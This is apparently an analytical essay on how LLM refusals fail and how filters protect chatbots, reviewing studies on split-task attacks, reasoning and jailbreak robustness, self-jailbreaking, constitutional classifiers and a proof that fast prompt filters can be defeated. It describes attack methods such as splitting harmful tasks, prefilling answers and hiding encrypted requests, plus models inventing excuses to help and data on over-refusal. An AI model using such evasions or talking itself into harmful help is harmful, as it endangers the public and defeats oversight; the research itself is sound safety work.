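Suppose a burglar asks a chatbot when the last train leaves a village. The answer completes the burglar's plan, but any traveller might ask the same question. If one asker in 100,000 is a burglar, refusing would deny the answer to 99,999 honest people, and the burglar could still find it in a printed timetable.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave seven AI agents harmful tasks, either whole or as separate steps with the conversation cleared after each one. Six of the agents refused 88–96% of the whole tasks, but only about 6–17% of the same tasks when they were split up. The researchers infer that the agents' safety training depends on seeing the whole task.

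It may be unfair to fault the agents for refusing so few tasks. Three safety classifiers rated about 97% of the individual steps harmless, and the average task had six steps. If each step has an independent 3% chance of looking harmful, about 17% of tasks would contain at least one such step (1 − 0.97^6). By that rough estimate, the most cautious agents refused about as many tasks as contained a harmful-looking step.

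Whether answering is a failure of the model depends on what information the model had. In the long-context study, every piece was in the prompt and the model itself put them together, so a harmful answer was a failure. If the earlier steps took place in other conversations, the model could not infer the goal, however well it understood the request, because it lacked the necessary information. The agents in Kothamasu and colleagues' study fall in between. They had no memory of earlier steps, but they worked in the same files and databases throughout, so a careful agent could sometimes have noticed what was already there.

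One could object that a harmful outcome is just as bad whether or not the model could have foreseen it. That is a reason for refusing some questions even when the asker is almost certainly honest. If p is the chance that an asker means harm, H the harm that a refusal would prevent and B the benefit to an honest asker, then refusing is worthwhile when:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

With p at one in 100,000, H has to be about 100,000 times as large as B to justify a refusal. A question about train times falls far short of that ratio, but a narrow technical question about a weapon that could kill thousands might reach it. A developer can have the model refuse such questions as a matter of policy, without relying on it to recognise anyone's plan. The drawback is over-refusal, which would mostly affect honest researchers in those subjects.

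For everything else, it is better to look for the harm where the pieces come together. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors outside the model could detect split tasks well when they read the whole exchange, but often raised the alarm at the wrong moment. Kothamasu and colleagues cite a real attack of this kind, an espionage campaign from November 2025 in which attackers divided a cyberattack into subtasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But if attackers spread the steps over several accounts or several companies' models, there may be no monitor that can read the whole exchange.

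## Whether thinking before answering makes refusal deeper

If the harm in a request is clear only after several pieces are combined, a model should combine them before it starts to answer. It can do this in a reasoning trace, where it can also decode a disguised request, compare it with a rule, or drop a bad plan. Refusal would then depend on the model's assessment of the whole request, whereas in shallow alignment it depends on the first few words of the answer.

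Several experiments support the hope that thinking before answering makes refusal deeper, but others suggest that models mostly use their reasoning trace to justify what they were going to do anyway.

### Teaching a model the rules

The best-known way to train a model for this comes from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). OpenAI attributes many safety failures to two causes. Models have to answer instantly, and they have to work out the safety rules from large numbers of labelled examples without ever reading the rules themselves. Deliberative alignment addresses both causes:

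1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model safety-related requests together with the written rules that apply to them. The model writes reasoning traces that refer to the rules, and then answers.
3. Another model, which can also read the rules, scores these traces and answers. OpenAI keeps the good ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the requests, traces and answers that remain.
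5. The model then practises by reinforcement learning, and the scoring model rewards answers that follow the rules.

Step 4 matters most because the rules are no longer in the prompt, so the model can reproduce the traces only by learning what the rules say and how to apply them. Older methods use written rules only to decide which answers to reward, so the model never trains on the rules themselves.

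OpenAI illustrates the result with an encoded request for a way to take payments that the police couldn't trace. In its reasoning trace, o1 decoded the text, identified the user's attempt to trick it, recalled the relevant policy and refused. Wei and colleagues used this kind of input to illustrate mismatched generalization. Decoding the request turned it into a plain one, which o1's training covered.

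This is only one example, but o1 also did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. Most of the defences described so far improved one but worsened the other. However, o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety training, and OpenAI measured over-refusal with XSTest, the older and easier of the two test sets that Jordan used.

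The guideline training of Wang, Qin and colleagues, which uses a similar method, gives better evidence that the reasoning traces themselves help. It protected a model against unfamiliar attacks much better than ordinary refusal training on the same harmful requests.

### Giving a model more time

One can also let the model think for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied only how much computation two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, spent on reasoning. They did not train the models against the attacks.

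The clearest results come from arithmetic. The researchers told the model to ignore a marked stretch of text, and let an attacker fill it with anything that might make the model answer wrongly. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker could write more text, but for any fixed amount of text, the success rate fell towards zero as the model thought for longer. With some attacks the rate rose at first, probably because a model that hardly thinks can't follow the attacker's instructions either.

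These tasks test whether a model sticks to an instruction, not whether it refuses to cause harm. Zaremba and colleagues chose them because the right answer is always clear. They compare the model to a judge and the safety rules to the law. More time to think can help the model apply the rules more reliably, but it won't fill gaps in the rules themselves.

The results for harmful requests were mixed. With more thinking, the models became steadily more robust to a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks. Forty human red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful attacks at each level, then tried each attack at the other four levels.

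| Measure | Level 1 (least thinking) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The setting with the most thinking took about twice as many attempts to break as the setting with the least. The chance of success per attempt fell from about 9% to about 4%. This is a real gain, but an attacker could cancel it by trying for twice as long.

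The bottom row probably exaggerates the trend, because all the attacks tried at level 1 came from higher levels, where weak attacks tend to fail, and all those tried at level 5 came from lower levels. But this can't be the whole explanation, because if thinking made no difference, attacks from every level would be equally strong.

More thinking hardly helped against a program that rewrote each harmful request up to 25 times, learning from the model's replies. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules. The program soon learned to remove any sign of harmful intent, and the remaining request often deserved an answer. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, since most of the answers to Karne's softened requests were still harmful.

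At all but the lowest level, attacks also succeeded more often when the model's thinking was among the longest 5% for that level than when it was of median length. This may be because harder cases take longer, but Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Smarter, Not Safer* (2025) reports a related hypothesis, refusal dilution, in which very long reasoning weakens the internal safety signal until it no longer triggers a refusal.

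Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer thinking also makes smaller open models more robust, but only while the reasoning stays hidden. When the reasoning steps were accessible, more thinking consistently made the models less robust.

For current commercial models, the evidence is mostly a remark in a July 2026 study by Timm and colleagues. They write that higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to jailbreak, because the model has more room to notice that a request is disguised. They give this as a reason for testing at high levels, but they did not compare levels. They also mention that a longer reasoning trace gives a separate monitor more to catch, which would make the system safer without making the model's own refusal deeper.

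Their results do show that thinking before answering is not enough to prevent jailbreaks. The expert found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though each ran at its highest available reasoning level.

### Whether the trace changes the outcome

The most direct challenge to the hopeful view comes from Ri and colleagues, who studied what the reasoning trace contributes to the decision to refuse in four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal.

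The researchers first trained probes on the model's activations at the first token of the trace to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. The probes scored 0.84 to 0.95. Their yes-or-no predictions were right about 76% to 88% of the time, averaged over refusals and answers.

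The first word alone had almost no predictive value, so the probe was detecting information that wasn't visible in the text. The signal stayed weak through nearly all of the prompt's activations, then rose sharply just before the model began to write.

An answer may be predictable before the model thinks, even if the model has not yet decided. A teacher can often predict which pupils will pass an exam, but the pupils still have to work out the answers. Some requests are also so plainly harmful or harmless that any sensible process would reach the same result. Finding out whether the thinking matters requires interfering with it.

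#### Resampling from a fixed point

Ri and colleagues did this by cutting traces short. For each prompt, they had the model write eight traces. They cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and generated eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of the eight answers that refuse, their measure of disagreement is:

continuation variance = 4 × q × (1 − q), averaged over the traces

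The measure is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. If each answer were decided by a coin toss, it would average 0.875.

If seven of the eight answers refuse, q is 0.875 and the variance is 4 × 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.44, the lowest possible value other than 0. In all four models, the average variance was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut, so all eight answers must have agreed for more than half of the cuts. The average fell further at later cuts.

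After the first fifth of the trace, then, chance has little effect on whether the model refuses. The effect of later thinking is harder to judge. If the model resumes thinking after the cut, agreement among the eight answers means that further thinking rarely changes the result. If it has to answer at once, agreement shows only a firm inclination at that point, which more thinking might still reverse. The first fifth of a long trace can also contain a good deal of reasoning.

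#### Changes of mind in the text

Another experiment examined switches between refusal and compliance within a trace. Three stronger models labelled every sentence in a sample of traces as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance, or neutral. Only 15% to 34% of the traces switched at all. For each switch, Ri and colleagues cut the trace just before and just after it, and generated 100 answers from each cut.

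Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. About three quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome. A model could write that it should be careful, or that the request might be fine after all, and then respond as it would have without that sentence.

When a switch did have a significant effect, it moved the outcome in the direction of the words 87% to 98% of the time. These exceptions are encouraging because they show that the models can deliberate about safety, even though they seldom do.

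#### Stricter or better

Ri and colleagues also compared each model's answers with thinking turned on and off, using 32 answers per prompt in each condition. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, the majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts.

When turning thinking on changed a model's results, it never reduced both harmful answers and over-refusal. Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more with all kinds of prompts, including harmful ones, while GPT-OSS refused more prompts, both harmful and harmless.

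This distinction is easy to miss in studies that test only harmful requests. Suppose a model answers 20% of harmful requests and refuses 10% of harmless ones. If thinking lowers the first figure to 8% and leaves the second at 10%, the model has become better at telling the requests apart. If the first falls to 8% but the second rises to 25%, the model may only have become stricter, and a developer could have got much the same effect by telling it to refuse when in doubt.

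Existing defences had a similar problem. The researchers tested three that insert safety reminders into the trace and six that retrain the model. None of the 36 combinations of defence and model lowered both the share of harmful prompts answered and the share of harmless prompts refused. The table shows one defence of each kind, with the two shares in that order in each cell.

| Model | Original | SafePath (reminder at the start of the trace) | RAPO (training to match the safety analysis to the risk) |
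|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9%, 6.0% | 68.2%, 13.5% | 34.7%, 35.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6%, 21.2% | 30.7%, 49.1% | 17.7%, 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3%, 38.5% | 31.9%, 71.9% | 55.4%, 53.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5%, 44.9% | 22.5%, 48.8% | 44.0%, 67.5% |

The rates of harmful answers are high partly because Ri and colleagues left out sets of harmful prompts that the models already handled well. All four models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the study did not cover multi-turn conversations.

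### When the model supplies its own excuse

Thinking can also make a model less safe without any attack. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open models given extra training on mathematics, science or code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the direct requests in StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful prompts. After the extra training, which contained nothing harmful, the rate was 60% to 95%. The effect appeared in several model families, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and as few as 1,000 training examples could cause it.

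In many of the traces, the model produced a justification for helping. Asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this. In other traces, the model treated the request as fiction or research. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the justifications resemble those that human attackers supply.

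The models seem to have recognised that the requests were harmful. In more than 85% of these traces, the model called the request harmful or illegal before giving a reason to continue. When asked only to classify the requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. Like FAR.AI's labelling check, this classification test has the weakness of covering only harmful requests. The traces are better evidence, and they show the pattern described in the argument's third step, where the model recognises the harm and helps anyway.

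To test whether the excuses matter, Yong and Bach took 102 traces and cut each one off at a sentence containing an excuse. They had the model rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone, leaving the text before it unchanged. They then measured how far the original and rewritten sentences each moved the model's activations along two directions, one for compliance and one for the model's estimate of the request's harmfulness.

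| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten without an excuse | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The excuses changed the model's internal state. When the researchers pushed the activations back towards perceived harm just after an excuse, the model refused more often, and stronger pushes had more effect. This result calls for some caution because, in Kwon's controls, almost any disturbance made his model refuse more.

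Two other results suggest that the excuse is not the underlying cause of the harmful answers. In the model studied most closely, the compliance score was strongly positive at the last token of the request, before the model had written a word, whereas the original model's score was strongly negative. This fits the finding of Ri and colleagues that activations reveal the likely outcome before the trace begins. Self-jailbreaking accounted for only about 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, which means that many came without any excuse.

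Yong and Bach's fix supports the same conclusion. They added 50 examples of safety reasoning to the 1,000 training examples, and the new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests with no loss of reasoning ability. Yet about 37% of its safe answers still followed traces that contained an excuse for complying. The model had become less inclined to comply, so an excuse in the trace no longer led it to do so.

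It is less clear that the repaired model had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because the main tests did not measure over-refusal. The 50 examples came from a collection called STAR-1, which Ri and colleagues also tested as a defence. In their tests, training Qwen3-8B on the whole collection cut its harmful answers from 86.9% to 41.0% but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 45.5%. Training on only 50 examples may raise over-refusal less.

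### What deliberative training leaves behind

The models in the self-jailbreaking study had learned to reason about mathematics and code, not safety. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied small open models that had learned to reason about safety rules. Much as in OpenAI's method, the small models learned from reasoning traces written by larger reasoning models that were given the rules.

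The training made refusal harder to break. The success rate of an automated attacker that adapted to the model's replies fell from 68% to 18% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 88% to 68% for Llama 3.2 1B. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning, because the trained models had also seen many more safety examples than the originals.

The trained models were also inconsistent. When the researchers generated eight answers to each request, many requests that got an unsafe answer on a single try got safe answers more than half the time. Pathmanathan and Huang trace the unsafe answers to the original model, before the training. The trained model's activations were closer to the original model's on unsafe answers than on safe ones.

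They used this to choose among answers. The system generates eight answers, compares the two models' activations at the end of each, and keeps the one where the activations differ most. On three sets of harmful requests, this cut the attack success rate by a further 28% to 35% in relative terms, but the model lost about 8% of its mathematics score and 11% of its general knowledge score.

The selection works, but it doesn't show where the unsafe answers come from. The original model would rarely write a refusal that cites safety rules, so such a response may stand out simply because it is a refusal. In that case the method would favour refusals of every kind, and tests of mathematics and general knowledge wouldn't reveal the resulting over-refusal.

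Ri and colleagues found that their models' answers mostly agreed once the first fifth of a trace was fixed. If that is also true of these models, the inconsistency must arise early, when one attempt happens to begin with safer reasoning than another.

### Comparing models with and without reasoning

If thinking had a large effect in one direction, comparing reasoning models with similar models that answer immediately should reveal it. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three such pairs from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families. On average, attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the others.

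That small difference hides large ones in both directions.

| Type of test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attack that refines itself | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Direct requests for malicious code | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Injected web scripts | 33.1% | 4.4% |

Reasoning seems to have helped when the harm was easy to see and hurt when the attack was more elaborate. In all three families, the reasoning model complied less often with requests for malicious code. The two largest increases are less certain, because each comes from a single attack and the Llama pair showed decreases on both.

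The pairs are also not well matched. The Qwen model without reasoning is a coding specialist. The two Llama models differ in size, and NVIDIA trained one while Meta trained the other. Only the DeepSeek pair avoids these problems. About half of the 35 tests were role-play attacks, so they dominate the average.

### Whether the studies disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from using "thinking" for different changes to a model.

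| Study | Models | What changed | Over-refusal measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 and earlier commercial models | Training on written safety rules, among other things | Yes | Better on both measures |
| Zaremba and colleagues | o1-preview and o1-mini | Amount of thinking | No | More robust, except where rules were ambiguous |
| Ri and colleagues | Four small open models | Thinking on or off | Yes | No model better on both measures |
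| Yong and Bach | Small and medium open models | Training on harmless mathematics, science or code | Not in the main tests | Many more harmful answers |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Small open models | Training on safety reasoning | No | More robust but inconsistent |
| Krishna and colleagues | Three pairs of open models | Reasoning model or not | No | Little difference on average |

Seen this way, most of the results are compatible. Training that rewards only correct mathematics does not reward a model for using its trace for safety, and it may erode the refusals the model had. Training on safety rules teaches the model what to look for in a request, and more time to think then helps. GPT-OSS-20B was the only model Ri and colleagues tested that refused more when it thought, and Fu and colleagues found that the larger GPT-OSS model became much safer against split requests when it thought for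 longer.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) generalizes this into the hypothesis that extra thinking makes a model more robust to the extent that the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. Models that are already robust would gain the most from thinking, and weak ones would gain little. The paper consistently finds this pattern and reports that model size doesn't explain it. If the hypothesis is right, extra thinking makes good safety training more effective but can't replace it.

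OpenAI reports that deliberative alignment reduced both harmful answers and over-refusal, which still conflicts with Ri and colleagues' finding that neither thinking nor any of six kinds of safety training reduced both. The difference could be due to better training at OpenAI or to an easier test. OpenAI measured over-refusal with XSTest, which is fairly easy, whereas Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B refused 38.5% and 44.9% of Ri and colleagues' harmless prompts even without an added defence.

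Another possibility is that deliberative alignment works, but not because the model thinks before answering. A model trained on written rules may refuse better even when it answers immediately. In *More Thinking, Less Talking*, Wang, Tang and colleagues ask whether a model can get the full benefit of safety reasoning without writing it down. If it can, the depth comes from the training, and the written reasoning is mainly a way of delivering it.

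There is fairly strong evidence that safety reasoning in training helps, and weaker evidence that thinking at the time of the answer does. The best results for thinking at answer time come from arithmetic, and the gains on harmful requests may partly reflect a stricter model.

### A test on a leading model

Someone with full access to a leading closed model could settle much of this by turning off the outer filters and running the same model at every level of thinking, including none. They would test it on harmful requests, both plain and disguised, and on harmless requests that look similar. If thinking makes refusal deeper, the model should answer fewer harmful requests with more thinking, without refusing more harmless ones.

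The disguised requests should include structured reasoning attacks, where the harm may become apparent only after the model has worked through part of the task. A decision made before the reasoning trace begins can't take that harm into account. If the trace doesn't help in these cases, it probably won't help in others.

The tester would then cut the traces at several points. From each cut, they would have the model answer immediately in some runs and resume thinking first in others. If the two sets of answers differ, the later thinking affects the answers. To find out whether its content matters or only the extra computation, the tester could replace the rest of the trace with an equally long passage on another subject.

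A second experiment would separate the effect of thinking before answering from the effect of training. The developer would train two copies of the model on the same safety requests, one with reasoning about the rules and one with only the final answers, and test both with thinking on and off. If the copy trained on reasoning did just as well with thinking off, its performance would be due to the training.

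Outsiders can't do most of this, because companies usually hide the full reasoning trace and keep their filters on. The companies could do it with models and tools they already have.

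## When the system is robust and the model inside it may not be

An outsider who tests a commercial chatbot usually tests the model and its outer filters together, and the combination can be much more robust than the model alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tried thousands of jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which had worked on a model without safety training. With only its ordinary safety training, Claude gave harmful answers to 86% of them. When the researchers added filters for chemical weapons, the rate fell below 5%.

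An outer filter can block attacks even when the model behind it remains easy to exploit. This helps the company running the system, but it makes the system's test results a poor measure of the model's own robustness.

### How the filters work

Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what it should block, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category. The researchers then translate and reword these, wrap them in known kinds of jailbreak, and train smaller language models to tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones.

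An input classifier reads the prompt before the model answers. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless answers.

Two separate classifiers can miss an attack that is recognizable only when the request and the reply are read together. In the shop example, a supervisor who hears only the customers hears a riddle about fruit, and one who hears only the assistant hears "the second person". A supervisor who heard both could work out that the answer gave away the code. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that attackers exploited this gap by scattering a request through harmless-looking material or by having the model answer in disguised terms.

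An exchange classifier reads the model's answer together with the prompt. This helps it catch harmful requests scattered across a prompt, which often become detectable once the model begins to answer, because the model has to put the pieces together. It is especially useful against structured reasoning attacks, where the harm may not exist in any one part of the prompt.

Another kind of filter is a probe on the model's activations. Anthropic's probe computes a score at every token from all the model's layers, and smooths it so that one odd token can't stop an answer. The probe is hard to train because the labels apply to whole exchanges. If two answers share a harmless opening but only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe to rate that opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Training therefore gives most weight to the tokens that the probe rates as most harmful, so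 it can rate a harmless opening as harmless with little penalty.

Probes add very little computation because the model has already computed the activations they use. For a model with 27 billion weights, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

Anthropic's production system combines the two. The probe screens everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is:

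score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

### Robustness, false refusals and cost

Anthropic's 2025 prototype was robust but unusable. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody got it to answer all ten in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, with filters only for chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

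The next table compares the four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Here, a jailbreak is serious if it gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
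| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers, cheap one first | 27.8 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the older system added about a quarter to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 filters did, the production system would add less than 1%.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the production system over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the older system's rate, they would have found 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. None of their attacks got the model to answer all eight questions, but that doesn't prove no such attack exists. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the two-classifier system either, yet experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

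A refusal rate of 0.05% is only one request in 2,000, but the refusals probably fall mostly on people who work in the sensitive subjects. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions, and the probe in the newer work flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### Why a strong system says little about its model

For an attack to succeed, it has to get past the filter and then get an answer from the model. In simplified form:

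system's attack success rate = share of attacks that pass the filter × share of those that the model answers

Suppose one system's filter lets through 2% of attacks and its model answers half of those. Another system's filter lets through half of attacks and its model answers 2% of those. Both systems have an attack success rate of 1%. If the models answered blocked attacks at the same rate as the ones that got through, removing the filters would raise the success rate to 50% for the first system and 2% for the second.

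Anthropic's own measurements resemble the first system. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random sample of the prompts attackers had sent to the prototype. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and one with safety training to about 14%. The input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Safety training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that worked without it, and the filters stopped nearly all the rest.

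This comparison is somewhat unfair to safety training. The attackers wanted to beat the whole system, so they probably dropped approaches that the model refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model. In Jordan's tests, the much newer Opus 5 itself refused about nine in ten of the direct requests that reached it.

Still, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers compared filters guarding different Claude models and argued that the difference between models hardly affected the comparison, because the classifiers mainly determine how robust the system is. If they are right, a weaker model behind the same filters would have scored about as well, so the score isn't evidence that the model is strong.

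The problem is most extreme for Claude Fable 5. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each company's system blocked their direct requests before the model generated anything. In each cell, the first number is for technical goals with no stated purpose, and the second is for goals with an obvious harmful purpose.

| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
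|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 38.9%, 38.9% | 2.8%, 0% | 2.8%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Biological | 80.6%, 83.3% | 97.2%, 100% | 80.6%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.8%, 8.3% | 0%, 0% | 19.9%, 2.8% | 100%, 100% |
| Explosives | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 5.6%, 11.1% | 100%, 100% |
| Cyberattacks | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 80.6%, 94.4% | 100%, 100% |

Fable 5's own refusal rate on these requests is therefore unknown. In the last category and the two above it, nothing blocked the direct requests before they reached Gemini, and it answered only one of the 216 goals. Yet random search found universal jailbreaks in all three domains. Unless a later filter produced the refusals, Gemini reliably refuses plain requests but answers disguised ones, as the argument describes.

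Biology was the only domain in which random search found no universal jailbreak for Gemini or Grok, and it was also the domain in which their filters blocked most of the direct requests. That suggests the filters were the main reason the search failed there. GPT-5.6 Sol also had no universal jailbreaks in chemistry, but filters that act before the model answers can't explain that result, because they blocked almost none of the direct chemistry requests. Either the model itself resisted the attacks or a filter acted later, on its reasoning or its answer.

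Some apparent differences between models may also come from how often they reply. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that, among prompts that got a reply, an automated attack succeeded about equally often against the two models, although Fable 5 replied far less often.

### Where the filter gives no protection

The difference matters most when anyone can download the model. A company can run filters on its own servers, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. They can also write the opening of the model's answer, the attack that defeated Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals almost every time. That leaves only whatever protection training built into the weights. The same would be true of a closed model if someone stole its weights.

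A filter that works in one deployment can also fail in another. Sharma and colleagues tested theirs in a chatbot with preset questions, and they leave open how well it would work in other settings. Even in that test, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer. Probes are also harder to reuse, since each one depends on the activations of a particular model and developers can't simply attach it to the next model.

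A filter covers only the harms that its developers chose. Gemini's system blocked nearly every direct request about biology before the model answered, but none about cyberattacks. Anthropic designed the classifiers in both papers to block content about weapons, so the results don't measure protection against fraud or invasions of privacy, where the model's own refusals may be the main protection.

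General-purpose filters cover more subjects, but they make more mistakes. *TRACE* (2026) compared many of them and found that some, such as the ShieldGemma models, blocked a lot of safe content, while others, such as LlamaGuard-4 and WildGuard, more often let unsafe content through. The filters also had more trouble detecting harm in encoded prompts, so they can suffer from the same mismatched generalization as refusal training.

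### A proof that some models defeat every fast prompt filter

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no prompt filter could be good enough. The failures so far, though, might be engineering problems that better filters could solve.

Their main theorem starts with any source of harmless prompts, as long as the prompts are varied enough. If time-lock puzzles exist, then there are a language model and a source of malicious prompts for which all of the following hold:

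- The malicious prompts can make the model produce harmful output.
- Writing them takes about as long as writing the harmless ones.
- No prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers, because every step needs the result of the one before. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the best-known version in 1996. The solver has to compute:

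solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, r is a random number, and t sets how long the work takes. The solver starts with r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n ("mod n").

The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so n is 77, and r is 2 and t is 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker divides the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16. If the primes are large enough, nobody knows a practical way for the solver to find them and use the same shortcut.

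The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a request inside an ordinary-looking prompt. Writing a harmless prompt involves many arbitrary choices, such as whether to begin with "Hi" or "Hello", and a program could make them by tossing coins. The attacker instead makes them using the bits of a puzzle and of an encrypted request that only the puzzle's solution can unlock. Both look random, so the prompt looks like any other.

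The model in the proof uses the process that generates harmless prompts to work backwards from a prompt's wording to the coin tosses behind it. It then solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. If it could still tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, it could also tell the puzzle and its encrypted message from random noise, which the proof assumes it can't do.

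Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof is artificial. They designed it to look for hidden puzzles, and the theorem doesn't show that Claude or GPT behaves this way. But they argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them. They cite a weakness in Ethereum contracts that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity until an attacker used it to steal over $60 million in 2016.

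The theorem's condition that the filter is faster than the model is realistic, since a filter that used as much compute as the model would be hard to justify. Reasoning models probably widen this gap, because a model may spend thousands of tokens working through a prompt that the filter reads once. The harm in a structured reasoning attack may become apparent only after that work. This is a looser version of the theorem's argument, without the mathematical guarantee.

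The theorem also applies only to prompt filters. If the model responds with a recognisable weapon recipe, an output filter can still stop it. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. But it applies where the harm in an answer is hard to detect, as with a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They accept that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise.

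### Whether the proof's assumption still holds

The theorem depends on an assumption that nobody has proved. Anyone who can factor n into its two primes can take the maker's shortcut. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) treats factoring as the only way to avoid the repeated squaring, so a fast factoring method would be the most direct threat.

In November, Google's Cogentic system proved that a new factoring algorithm is faster than any earlier one with a proven running time. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) describes the result as a theoretical advance, not a practical threat to encryption. Methods used in practice were already estimated to be about as fast, though without a full proof, and a number can still be too large to factor in practice.

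On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not say which kind. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* identified it as elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses different mathematics from the squaring puzzle. If that is right, the puzzle is unaffected. Outsiders can't check whether the method extends to factoring, because the companies have not published it.

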